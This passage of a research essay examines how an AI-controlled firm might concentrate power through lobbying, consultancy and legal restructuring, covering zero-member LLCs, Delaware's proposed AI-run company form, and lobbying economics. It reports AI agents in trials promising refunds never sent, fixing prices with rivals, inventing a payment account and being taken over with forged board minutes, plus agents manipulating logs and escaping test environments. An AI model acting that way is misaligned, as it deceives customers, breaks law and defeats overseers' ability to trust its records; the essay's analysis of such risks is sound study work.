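# How an AI-controlled firm could use lobbying, consultancy and legal restructuring to concentrate power

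## The concern and the background it needs

Companies try to influence the rules that govern them, mostly by legal means. They write to legislators, comment on draft regulations, pay for political campaigns and register in whichever country or state has the law that suits them. The concern is that artificial intelligence could make these activities far more effective for one firm than for everybody else, and that the firm could then make its position permanent without breaking any law. The firm might be AI-controlled, meaning that an AI system makes the main decisions, whoever owns the firm on paper. It might also belong to a few people who command many AI systems and employ hardly anyone. Nobody has documented an AI-controlled multinational, so claims about how one would behave are projections from evidence about ordinary firms and from tests of AI systems.

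The concern is a feedback loop. A firm gains influence over a rule, and the rule gives it an advantage, such as a licence that rivals cannot get or compliance costs that they cannot afford. The advantage brings in money, and the firm spends part of it on more influence.

That chain does not require AI. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, describes it in ordinary companies and calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that came to rule Florence, because money buys political power that is then used to make more money. He argues that a firm with market power is both more able to influence politics and more in need of doing so. As an example of this ability, he says a firm can sway an official with the unspoken promise of a future job, but only if the firm looks likely to last. At the peak of the financial crisis, such a promise was worth little from Citigroup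 but a good deal from JPMorgan Chase. The firm also needs influence more because it fears a hostile government, which could take more from a firm with large profits.

His oldest case is the East India Company, which received a fifteen-year monopoly in 1600 and kept it, for tea, until 1833. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly back. It also paid bribes, so it is an imperfect model for a concern about lawful means. The circle eventually broke, as it did in the United States, where Zingales credits the 1907 ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates, the antitrust law of 1914 and the New Deal with curbing the business power of the late nineteenth century.

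For the chain to end in permanent power, spending on influence has to sustain itself. Suppose that each dollar a firm spends on influence returns *g* dollars of extra profit, and that the firm spends a share *s* of that profit on more influence. Each round of spending is then *s* × *g* times the last, so spending grows if *s* × *g* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, however profitable the first round was. *g* also falls over time, because opponents organise, legislators grow wary, and the firm uses up the cheapest favours first. The concern about AI therefore depends on AI keeping *g* high for one firm while helping that firm's opponents much less. If everyone gets the same tools, the loop may not speed up at all.

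*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI also matters because it could weaken voters' check on corporate power. The paper predicts that companies that replace workers with AI will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of the change, and will grow wealthier as a result. Voters broke this cycle in the past. But the paper argues that states listen to their citizens partly because they need their taxes and work, and automation reduces both needs. Its evidence is an analogy with states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to listen. The analogy is suggestive, though oil states differ from automated economies in many other ways.

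### The company as a legal person

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons, while companies are juridical persons. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes the corporation as the most common kind of juridical person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that states have wide discretion over which entities count as legal persons. A company can own a factory, sign a lease and sue a supplier, and it still owns the factory if all its shareholders sell their shares. In the United States, a company can also lawfully take part in politics. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), an article on companies controlled by algorithms, lists free speech and spending on political campaigns among a company's rights.

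A company has no body, so it acts through people whose conduct the law attributes to it. Registration creates the company and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out, records its directors and registered office. In the East India Company's day, governments granted incorporation as a privilege to a few. Later, anyone could incorporate by completing a basic registration, and Zingales credits this change with a large increase in competition.

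Limited liability means that the owners of a company can normally lose only what they have put into it. If a founder invests $10,000 and the company fails owing $1 million, the creditors can take the company's assets but not the founder's house. Owners can still be liable for more if they personally guarantee a loan or commit wrongdoing themselves, and courts occasionally hold owners responsible for the company's debts when they have abused the corporate form. Limited liability lets people invest in businesses they do not manage, and it leaves some of the losses with creditors and anyone the business has injured.

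When one company owns another, the owner is called the parent and the company it controls is the subsidiary. The parent usually exercises control by voting for the subsidiary's directors. The two remain separate legal persons, so the parent does not ordinarily owe the subsidiary's debts. Most multinationals are groups of this kind, in which one company might hold the patents, another run the factory and dozens more sell in particular countries. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) suggests that an AI-controlled company might create a legally independent company, use it for some legal or illegal purpose and let it cease to exist, leaving the originator with no responsibility. This overstates the law, because a parent that directs a wrongful act can be liable for its own part in it. The separation protects the parent much better against ordinary debts, and new companies are cheap to create.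 Yampolskiy quotes LoPucki's figures of an hour and seventy dollars for the fastest and cheapest jurisdictions.

A company also need not do business where it is incorporated. It can have a Delaware charter, a head office in Texas and customers in fifty countries. In the United States, the law of the chartering state generally governs a company's "internal affairs", meaning the relations among the company, its officers, directors and shareholders. Employment, environmental and consumer law mostly depend on where the activity takes place, so a Delaware charter does not exempt a warehouse in California from Californian labour law. Tax is harder to tie to a place, because a corporate group can often choose which of its companies earns the profit. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats legal tax avoidance by multinationals as an example of their power relative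 to states. It also cites the efforts of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, to spread the tax revenue among the places where the firms operate.

### Where a firm can influence a rule

A statute begins as a bill with a sponsor, goes through committees and picks up amendments. At each step a firm can offer information, draft wording or political support. The resulting law can benefit the firm without looking like a favour. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that companies building large general-purpose AI models might lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power that keep newcomers out. Complying with regulation involves large fixed costs, which a big company can more easily afford. The same standard may also make the product safer, so a firm's motive for supporting a rule is a poor test of whether the rule serves the public.

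Statutes leave much of the detail to agencies. In the usual US procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment in writing, and the agency must answer the significant comments before it issues the final rule. Parties that the rule harms can then challenge it in court. Definitions, thresholds and test methods often determine who pays, and few members of the public read them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes technology firms that promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or differently built systems will struggle to comply.

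Agencies then have to enforce the rule. They have limited staff, so they choose which cases to open, which to settle and what guidance to issue. A firm can negotiate with them over these choices and litigate over what the rule means. Persuading a court to read the rule narrowly may help the firm as much as an amendment would, and it doesn't require a vote in the legislature.

A firm has no vote on treaties between governments, but it can advise the negotiators and supply them with technical material. Anything it gains this way tends to last, because a country must get its partners' consent to change a trade agreement or else withdraw, whereas a legislature can repeal its own statutes.

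*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also argues that an AI agent with influence over producing or enforcing the laws that apply to it has the opportunity to write its own law. This wouldn't require lobbying, because a government could decide by itself to have an AI draft its laws.

### AI agents and how far they can work alone

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, typically with access to software such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that agents differ from chatbots because they can plan and adapt their behaviour across long sequences of actions, rather than only respond to individual instructions. A chatbot might draft a comment on a proposed rule, whereas an agent might watch for new proposals, pick out those that affect the firm, draft the comments and file them.

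To run a firm, an agent must be able to work both for long periods and reliably. An agent that can complete day-long tasks may still fail at half of them. Small error rates also compound. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and mistakes go uncorrected, a 100-step job succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. These figures are pessimistic, because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors. But a second agent may be a weaker check than a second person. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that agents which share an underlying model may behave in highly correlated ways, and a checker with the same blind spot will miss the same mistake. Under the arrangements that *Law at the Speed of AI* describes, a human or a company is legally responsible for what the agent does, much as someone else can be for a minor's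 actions. The paper doubts that a responsible person can respond quickly enough to keep the agent within the law.

### What concentration of power means

*Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies the term only to a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. A large market share or a large fortune falls far short of that. Market share is a firm's portion of the sales in one market, and a firm with nearly all of them may still lose a case to a competition authority. Wealth is a claim on resources, which governments can tax. Power here means the ability to settle questions for people who cannot effectively refuse.

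Even the largest companies fall well short of this standard. 80,000 Hours puts Walmart's revenue at $680 billion against a world product of $110 trillion, or about 0.6 per cent. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of goods it bought from others, while world product counts only the value each producer adds. Zingales cites a ranking for 2015 in which 69 of the 100 largest corporate and government entities by revenue were corporations. He adds that these corporations lacked the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people.

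Size can, however, turn into power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes economic power from the state's authoritative power and from informational power over what people see and believe. It names lobbying, regulatory capture, political donations and privately owned infrastructure as the ways enterprises act on the state. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, the power at the upstream end belongs to a country rather than a firm. That country has a near-monopoly over refining and uses export licences where a firm would use prices.

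A position is entrenched if its holder can keep it even when rivals, voters or the state try to take it away. A firm might be entrenched, dictating the rules of a single industry for fifty years, without coming close to meeting Hadshar's definition. Evidence that a firm could entrench itself in one industry is therefore not evidence that it could gain the extreme power Hadshar describes.

### Where the concern comes from

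The idea that an AI could control a company came from company lawyers. LoPucki's article builds on work by Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2014 that existing American law lets someone put an algorithm in control of a company. A 2026 proposal in Delaware would create a legal form for companies managed by an AI agent. The ideas about lobbying come mostly from Nay, a researcher at Stanford University's Center for Legal Informatics, who had language models judge whether bills affected a company and write letters to the bills' sponsors. He worried that human oversight of routine letters to agencies and congressional staff might gradually fade, even if the AI did not seek power.

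A third body of writing deals with AI and the concentration of power in general. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that corporations have long lobbied to weaken the laws that restrict them, and suggests that AI could give them unprecedented control over the political system. *TASRA* (2023) describes a scenario, driven by competition, in which fully automated companies trade mainly with one another until people can no longer stop them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI among the great challenges ahead. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint and may use their own systems to sway the public.

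Each of these works covers part of the chain. We found no study that traces it from AI control of a firm to entrenched power with evidence at every link, though one may exist. *Unethical Research* (2016) describes the loop in a single paragraph, in which a malevolent AI lobbies for favourable laws because lobbying costs less than other routes to control, and the laws increase its influence. Yampolskiy comes closest to covering the whole chain. He describes AI-controlled companies that grow rich, turn wealth into political power, find loopholes in the law and found further companies.

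He argues this briefly and with little evidence, and two of his steps are flawed. He reads *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on corporate political spending, as permitting unrestricted donations to politicians. The decision lifted restrictions on independent corporate spending on elections but left in place the federal ban on direct corporate contributions to candidates. He also calculates that a million dollars, invested for 150 years at the past century's rate of return, would become $1.6 trillion before inflation. This implies a return of about 10 per cent a year and ignores tax. It also assumes that governments would leave the company alone for 150 years, which presupposes the permanence the argument was meant to establish.

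*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposite view and proposes a type of company that humans would own and AIs would run. It answers the objection that such companies would gradually disempower people by arguing that the returns from automation will flow somewhere in any case, and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks ownership or wealth settles the matter, but it is weaker against a chain of events in which the firm learns to influence regulation.

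## What makes a firm AI-controlled

The definition of an AI-controlled firm is awkward to apply because managers hand decisions to software gradually and may not notice when they have stopped making the main ones. Suppose a freight company must decide whether to drop its largest customer, which pays late and keeps demanding lower rates.

In a company that simply uses AI, a manager deciding whether to end a customer's contract asks a system to forecast profits with and without that customer. She weighs the forecast against what she knows about the customer's new owner, then decides. In a company whose executives follow AI advice by habit, the system recommends ending the contract and the executives end it, just as they followed its last two hundred recommendations. They still have full authority to refuse. In a company that an AI manages under human owners, the system ends the contract itself,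 and the owners learn of it from a monthly summary. They can still change the system's instructions, replace it or close the company. In a company where no human can overrule the AI, the system ends the contract and nobody has both the legal right and the practical means to reverse the decision.

Owners can lose the ability to overrule an AI system without giving up any legal power. If the system has run scheduling, pricing and payroll for five years, and the staff who understood them have left, switching it off might bankrupt the company within a week. Lawyers have written much more about companies with no human owner than about this kind of dependence, although dependence seems the more likely route to AI control.

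A company is AI-controlled if an AI manages it, even if its owners could stop the AI. A court can still fine the owners or order them to change the system. A company that simply uses AI is not AI-controlled. Companies whose managers follow an AI's advice out of habit are harder to classify.

### A director who signs everything

A company is AI-controlled if an AI system makes its decisions, even if a human legally runs it. Its only director might be a person who signs whatever the system proposes. Her signature binds the company, and a court can hold her to account for neglecting her duties. But if she would also have signed the opposite proposal, the system is making the decisions.

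Her approval record alone doesn't show whether she is reviewing the proposals. A hundred approvals without a refusal could mean that she never reads them, or that she reads them closely and they are good. It would help to know how long she spends on each one. If she approves four hundred contracts in an hour, for example, she has nine seconds for each. It would also help to know whether she has ever asked for a change, and what she does when someone deliberately includes a plainly bad proposal.

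Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow is a "shadow director" and can owe a director's duties. The Act makes an exception for professional advice, so a solicitor doesn't become a shadow director just by advising the company. An AI system cannot be a shadow director because the Act requires a person, though whoever operates the system might be one.

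An AI may also control some of a firm's decisions but not others. For example, it might set every price while humans choose which companies to buy. The decisions that matter most for political influence are about the budget, the firm's legal structure and its dealings with government.

### Companies with no human owner

The idea of a company that no human can overrule entered legal writing through the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners are called members. Members can arrange its management almost as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern relies on this freedom in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) to argue for putting an algorithm in charge.

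In one hypothetical case, a founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever a particular program determines, transfers some money to it, and then withdraws. The LLC remains a legal person with no owner, and the agreement still binds it to follow the program. The program gains no rights of its own, but it can use the company's. For example, if the program determines that something should be bought, the LLC buys it.

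The founder's withdrawal is the weak point because it leaves the LLC without a member. Bayern relied on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that a number of states have adopted, and the Act dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. He reads this rule as a default that the founder can override in the operating agreement, because it is not on the Act's list of provisions that an operating agreement may not change.

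His cross-ownership variant avoids the question. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company is now the other's only member, so neither ever lacks a member and no human owns any part of either.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the statute. An operating agreement is an agreement of the members, so it is odd for it to keep governing a company that has none. Legislators who let members customise their companies were presumably not providing for companies without members. State laws also differ, and Delaware's LLC Act dissolves a company that has lost its last member unless a new one joins in time. Cross-ownership satisfies the statutory wording but does not answer the objection about what legislators intended. A judge would also have to decide who may speak for A when it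 acts as B's member. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement.

LoPucki thinks the problem extends well beyond LLCs. He claims algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of legal entity in most countries, and he calls entities controlled this way "algorithmic entities". He expects them to do best at crime, where a controller that cannot go to prison has the greatest advantage. Ordinary corporations are an obstacle to his claim, at least in Delaware, whose corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person. But he also argues that governments do not know who controls the entities they charter, and this is harder to dispute. A human director who signs whatever the algorithm decides would satisfy the Delaware statute, and the state would not notice that an algorithm was in control.

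These constructions all need a willing human at the start. Government Technology reported that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, said an AI agent probably could not start an LLC by itself because the state's rules have various "human touches" built in.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's proposal began in 2025, when the legislature told the state's AI Commission to work with the secretary of state on a framework for testing AI agents. BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025) records no votes against the resolution in either house. According to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), a subcommittee took up the task and refined ideas from a separate group that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed. Spotlight Delaware reports that the principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in private practice.

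The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which has exactly one member. The member can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The member designates an AI agent as manager, and the agent runs the business without routine human supervision.

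The member can retrain the agent, read any of the company's records and dissolve the company when it likes, and only the member can sue to enforce the company's rights. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and one AIC cannot be the member of another, so neither of Bayern's constructions would work with AICs alone. The draft is meant to create a company that an AI manages under a human owner. However, the member may be an ordinary LLC, and the draft has no rule about who or what makes that LLC's decisions. The member must name an individual as its representative, but that individual could be another person who signs everything.

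The member must keep the company "adequately capitalized". The secretary of state sets a minimum amount, and the company must hold at least that much in cash or near-cash. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than the minimum. With a minimum of $1 million and liabilities of $4 million, the company would need more than $5 million in assets, including at least $1 million in cash or near-cash. It must also have enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due.

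In return, the member gets stronger limited liability. Courts sometimes hold an owner liable because the company was merely the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. Under the draft, neither ground would be enough if the AIC was adequately capitalised when it did the harm. The member loses this protection if they used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business they knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" unusually broadly, to include people who should have known that the law prohibited what they were doing.

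It is unclear how much this protects the member. Suppose an AIC with $5 million in assets causes $50 million of damage. The shield appears to limit the victims to the $5 million. But the draft also obliges the member to pay in more money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and it lets the company's creditors enforce that duty. On a literal reading, the member would then owe the other $45 million and more, so the shield would offer very little protection. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, mentions that Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, has also questioned whether the AIC would protect its owners as intended.

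The agent must record each of its actions in a signed activity log. Because many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or meant, the draft also presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended whatever an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If the agent is a language model trained on much of the internet, both would be presumed to know an enormous amount.

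AICs could operate only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules for approved participants. Each applicant would list the rules it wants waived, and the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. An AIC could deal only with other organisations, not individual consumers, and would have to tell them that the test is temporary and that Delaware does not endorse it. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. An AIC could conduct any lawful business except banking, so a company formed to lobby or advise clients on legislation could apply. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He replied "fair enough", and said he did not believe a company would do that in the real world.

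A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The voting members would be the secretary of state, who would chair it; the attorney general; the chief justice; the chair of the AI Commission; four people appointed by the governor; and two people appointed by the secretary of state. Four legislators would sit without a vote. Nobody could appeal its decisions on applications, and the records that participants submit would not be open to the public.

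Press accounts differ on the time limits, partly because the draft contains three. The sandbox lasts 30 months from its implementation, which must come within six months of enactment. Each test must finish within 24 months of the AIC's registration. The whole Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a September report by the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, said organisations would have 30 months to apply, but the draft lets the committee set the closing date for applications. A company that wanted the full 24 months before the sandbox closed would have to register within the sandbox's first six months.

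The draft may have changed since June. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's November account, describes a duty to build limits into the agent and have it check each activity against them before carrying it out. State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, has said that an attorney would review the logs. Neither requirement is in the June text.

### The argument over the AIC

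Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the fullest public case for the proposal in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Nay now runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems. They argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that a ban would fail. If the law gives an AI-run business a recognisable identity, they say, injured parties can sue it and officials can inspect its records. If no American state does so, they expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Technical.ly published a related argument that a court could order an ordinary LLC run by an AI to pay damages or stop its activity, and that the AI would have a reason to comply because the LLC would need to keep its business insurance.

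The warning about offshore activity is less persuasive than the rest. The draft doesn't stop anyone from letting an AI run an ordinary Delaware LLC, and Nay argued in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly prevent it. A founder who wants secrecy could take that route and avoid the capital rule, the log and the disclosures. The AIC would attract founders who value the liability shield and don't mind supervision. Delaware could learn a lot about these founders from the sandbox, but very little about the secretive ones, whom it has most reason to worry about.

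Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies could do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that he expected "an overly generous liability shield" without a good enough policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Patibanda-Sanchez responds that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to remove it.

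These critics have a stronger argument about deterrence than about limited liability, which every LLC has. A human manager who orders toxic waste dumped in a river can lose her job, her savings and her liberty. Fasken notes that such personal consequences deter a good deal of corporate wrongdoing, and an AI agent faces none of them. In an AIC the member is the only party left to deter, and the draft narrows the grounds for holding the member liable. Other law could still hold the member liable for its own conduct, which might include carelessly choosing an unsafe agent.

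Delaware's officials would rely heavily on records that the agent itself writes. Fasken points to recent incidents in which agents manipulated logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. WHYY connected the proposal with reports of AI agents that had escaped test environments, including the swarm that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, answered that those were technical sandboxes and Delaware's is a legal one. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The comparison is fair but limited, because a fire inspector can look at the building instead of relying on records like the agent's.

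The state also has a financial interest. More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and Spotlight Delaware puts the taxes and fees they pay at over $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new entity form would be "a huge benefit". At the draft's annual tax of $1,000, 20,000 AICs would add only 1 per cent to that $2 billion, so a 30-month trial would bring in almost nothing. A significant financial benefit depends on the AIC becoming permanent, and she has said she wants to be able to move it out of the sandbox and into the state's laws if the trial goes well.

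The dispute reached Congress in October 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on October 26. Comer feared that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he also objected to the secrecy of the state's partnership with Norm Ai and warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to shut out competitors. He asked for documents by November 9.

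The complaint has some basis. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out that the official who would run the programme had presented it jointly with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reported that the state paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September, and that Callahan and another member of the subcommittee are partners in an AI consultancy. Griffith says the subcommittee worked separately from the secretary of state and was not looking for vendors. None of this shows that anyone wrote the draft to favour a particular company. The $10,000 is a small sum, but Norm Ai could earn much more if AICs became common and needed its products.

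The bill has not been introduced, and because the legislature's session ended on July 1 (Delaware Public Media, *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference*, 2026), a sponsor would have to wait for the session that opens in January 2027. At the end of October, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. The bill imposes a tax, so it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. Comer's inquiry may fade first. Democrats take control of the US House on January 3 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026), and he will then lose the chair.

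### Trials of AI-run businesses

An AI agent also has to be competent to run a company, and the best-known tests so far have involved very small ones. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a refrigerator and some baskets. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and messaged customers, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

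Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, which used newer models, better tools and another AI agent as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but the agents remained weak on law. One was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered later, until somebody mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also proposed hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

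*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* the same month, described a similar machine in the newspaper's own newsroom. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its inventory. When the AI chief executive intervened, a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending its authority, and the agents accepted them. An AI manager has to work out who is entitled to give it orders, so somebody who deceives it about that can take control of the company without buying any shares.

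Simulations allow longer tests. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year, negotiating with suppliers by email. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, the best result at the time. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. The agent was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Claude promised refunds that it never sent, and in a version with competing machines it agreed with its rivals to fix prices. An owner who gave the same instruction to an AI running a real company might get unlawful conduct without asking for it.

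These businesses were tiny, and newer models are considerably more capable, so the losses are weak evidence of what an AI could manage now. Each business also had human owners who could switch off the AI managing it at any time, so none provides evidence about a firm that nobody can overrule.

### Rules aimed at control

If LoPucki is right that governments cannot tell who controls a company, they could require companies to report it. Laws on beneficial ownership require a company to name the individuals who ultimately own or control it, even if they do so through other companies. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 defines these individuals as those who own at least 25 per cent of a company or exercise substantial control over it. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were most of the companies the Act was meant to cover.

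AI control would be hard to record even in a well-enforced register, because these laws define a beneficial owner as a human being. Under European Union rules, a company that cannot identify such a person must enter its senior managers instead. An AI-controlled company whose director signs everything would enter her name, and the register would look complete. On a more useful form, the company would state whether an AI system makes the main decisions, who can change its instructions and who can shut it down. Dishonest founders would lie on it, but that is an offence, and prosecutors can often prove it more easily than the conduct the lie conceals.

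Some laws go further and require a human in charge. British companies must have at least one director who is a natural person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Such rules give courts someone to question and, if necessary, punish, but on their own they don't make that person exercise any control. Lawmakers could add a duty to review important decisions, with personal liability for approving them unread. They could also require the human to be able to stop the system. Delaware's draft, for example, would require applicants to swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent. Such a rule would do little where an owner can stop the system but depends on it too much to do so.

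Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have instead denied legal personhood to AI. These statutes were a response to proposals to make the AI itself a legal person. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) explores that possibility for AI directors and managers. The statutes have little effect on the companies in this section, because in Bayern's LLC and Delaware's AIC the company is the legal person and the AI only decides what the company does. To stop this, a state would have to restrict who or what may manage a company, and then decide how to treat companies from states with looser rules.

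*How to Count AIs* takes the opposite approach, proposing to register AI-run companies so that the law has something stable to hold responsible. It gives the example of a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a system from another developer and sends out cheaper agents from a third. If the repair damages a neighbour's network, it is hard to tell which AI did it, or even how many there were. If the company were registered, the neighbour could sue it and collect from its assets without having to identify the agent responsible. The proposal assumes that the AIs running the company would respond to the threat of losing those assets. The Delaware draft defines the manager as a single designated agent and has no rule for cases where that agent delegates its work to others.

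## Lobbying and what AI changes in it

Lobbying means trying to influence the decisions of lawmakers or officials through information, argument, access or support. An AI-controlled firm would probably do it much as other firms do. How much AI would help depends on why lobbying works, and political scientists disagree about that.

Some researchers treat lobbying as an exchange. A firm gives a legislator something that helps her stay in office, such as campaign money or a new plant in her district, and she gives the firm some of the policy it wants. In Grossman and Helpman's model of tariffs, for example, contributions are bids for protection. An explicit deal would be bribery, so each side has to trust the other to return the favour. On this view, AI matters little because it doesn't make campaign contributions cheaper.

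Others see lobbyists as suppliers of information. A legislator voting on pesticide limits can't know what each limit would cost. The manufacturer knows, but it has a reason to exaggerate. She can believe it if its interests are close to hers, if she can check the claim, or if the firm would lose her trust by lying. Expense can also make a claim believable. Suppose a proper study costs $50,000. A firm that stands to lose $1 million from the rule will pay for one, but a firm that stands to lose $10,000 won't, so she can infer from receiving a study that the firm has a lot at stake. If AI can produce a similar-looking study for $50, both firms will send one, and she can no longer infer this. Cheap drafting could therefore make each submission less persuasive, at least until legislators find another way to tell who has a serious stake.

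In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists do work for legislators who already agree with them. This would explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with allies, which is odd if their job is to buy votes or change minds. A legislator may care about twenty issues but have enough staff for five. A bill on rural clinics might take her office 200 hours, but only 50 if a hospital group supplies the draft, the cost estimates and a list of undecided colleagues. She can then do more on clinics even though her views haven't changed.

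AI should matter most if Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists provide labour. But AI can also do this work for the legislator's own office. If her staff can produce a decent draft in an afternoon, she has less need for the hospital group's draft. A lobbyist with AI would gain most in legislatures that have few staff and are slow to adopt the same tools.

### What lobbying by people achieves

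Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that firms would give far more if money reliably bought policy. Candidates, parties and organisations spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, when the federal government was spending about $2 trillion a year. The three researchers also reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions changed legislators' votes, and found that roughly three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one. They concluded that most donors give because they like taking part in politics, and that few see their donations as an investment.

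Lobbying may pay better than donating. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied a 2004 tax holiday in which Congress let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at an effective tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. They calculated that 93 firms spent $283 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or about $220 for each dollar spent.

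This often-quoted figure is a poor guide to what another dollar of lobbying would earn. The study picked a campaign that had succeeded, though that alone doesn't explain the result, since at these returns lobbying would have paid even with a one in 200 chance of success. But about 840 companies used the tax holiday, including many that had not lobbied for it, so a firm's own lobbying can't have been responsible for everything it saved. It is also hard to see why the firms stopped spending at $283 million if another dollar would have brought in $220.

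In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang studied proposals that failed as well as those that passed. She estimated that lobbying changed a proposal's chance of enactment only slightly, yet earned an average return of over 130 per cent because so much money was at stake. At $2.30 back for each dollar spent, a firm would have to put about 43 per cent of its gains, a large share, into more lobbying for the spending to sustain itself. This calculation assumes that returns never fall.

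*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 per cent of them. When it did change, it tended to change a lot. The side with more money did not win much more often, partly because large coalitions usually had both rich and poor members and faced opponents who were just as mixed. Since policy usually stays the same, a firm that wants to stop a new rule has a considerable advantage over one that wants to create one. That is reassuring if an AI-controlled firm needs new law to gain its position, but not if it already has what it wants.

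### Which parts of the work become cheap

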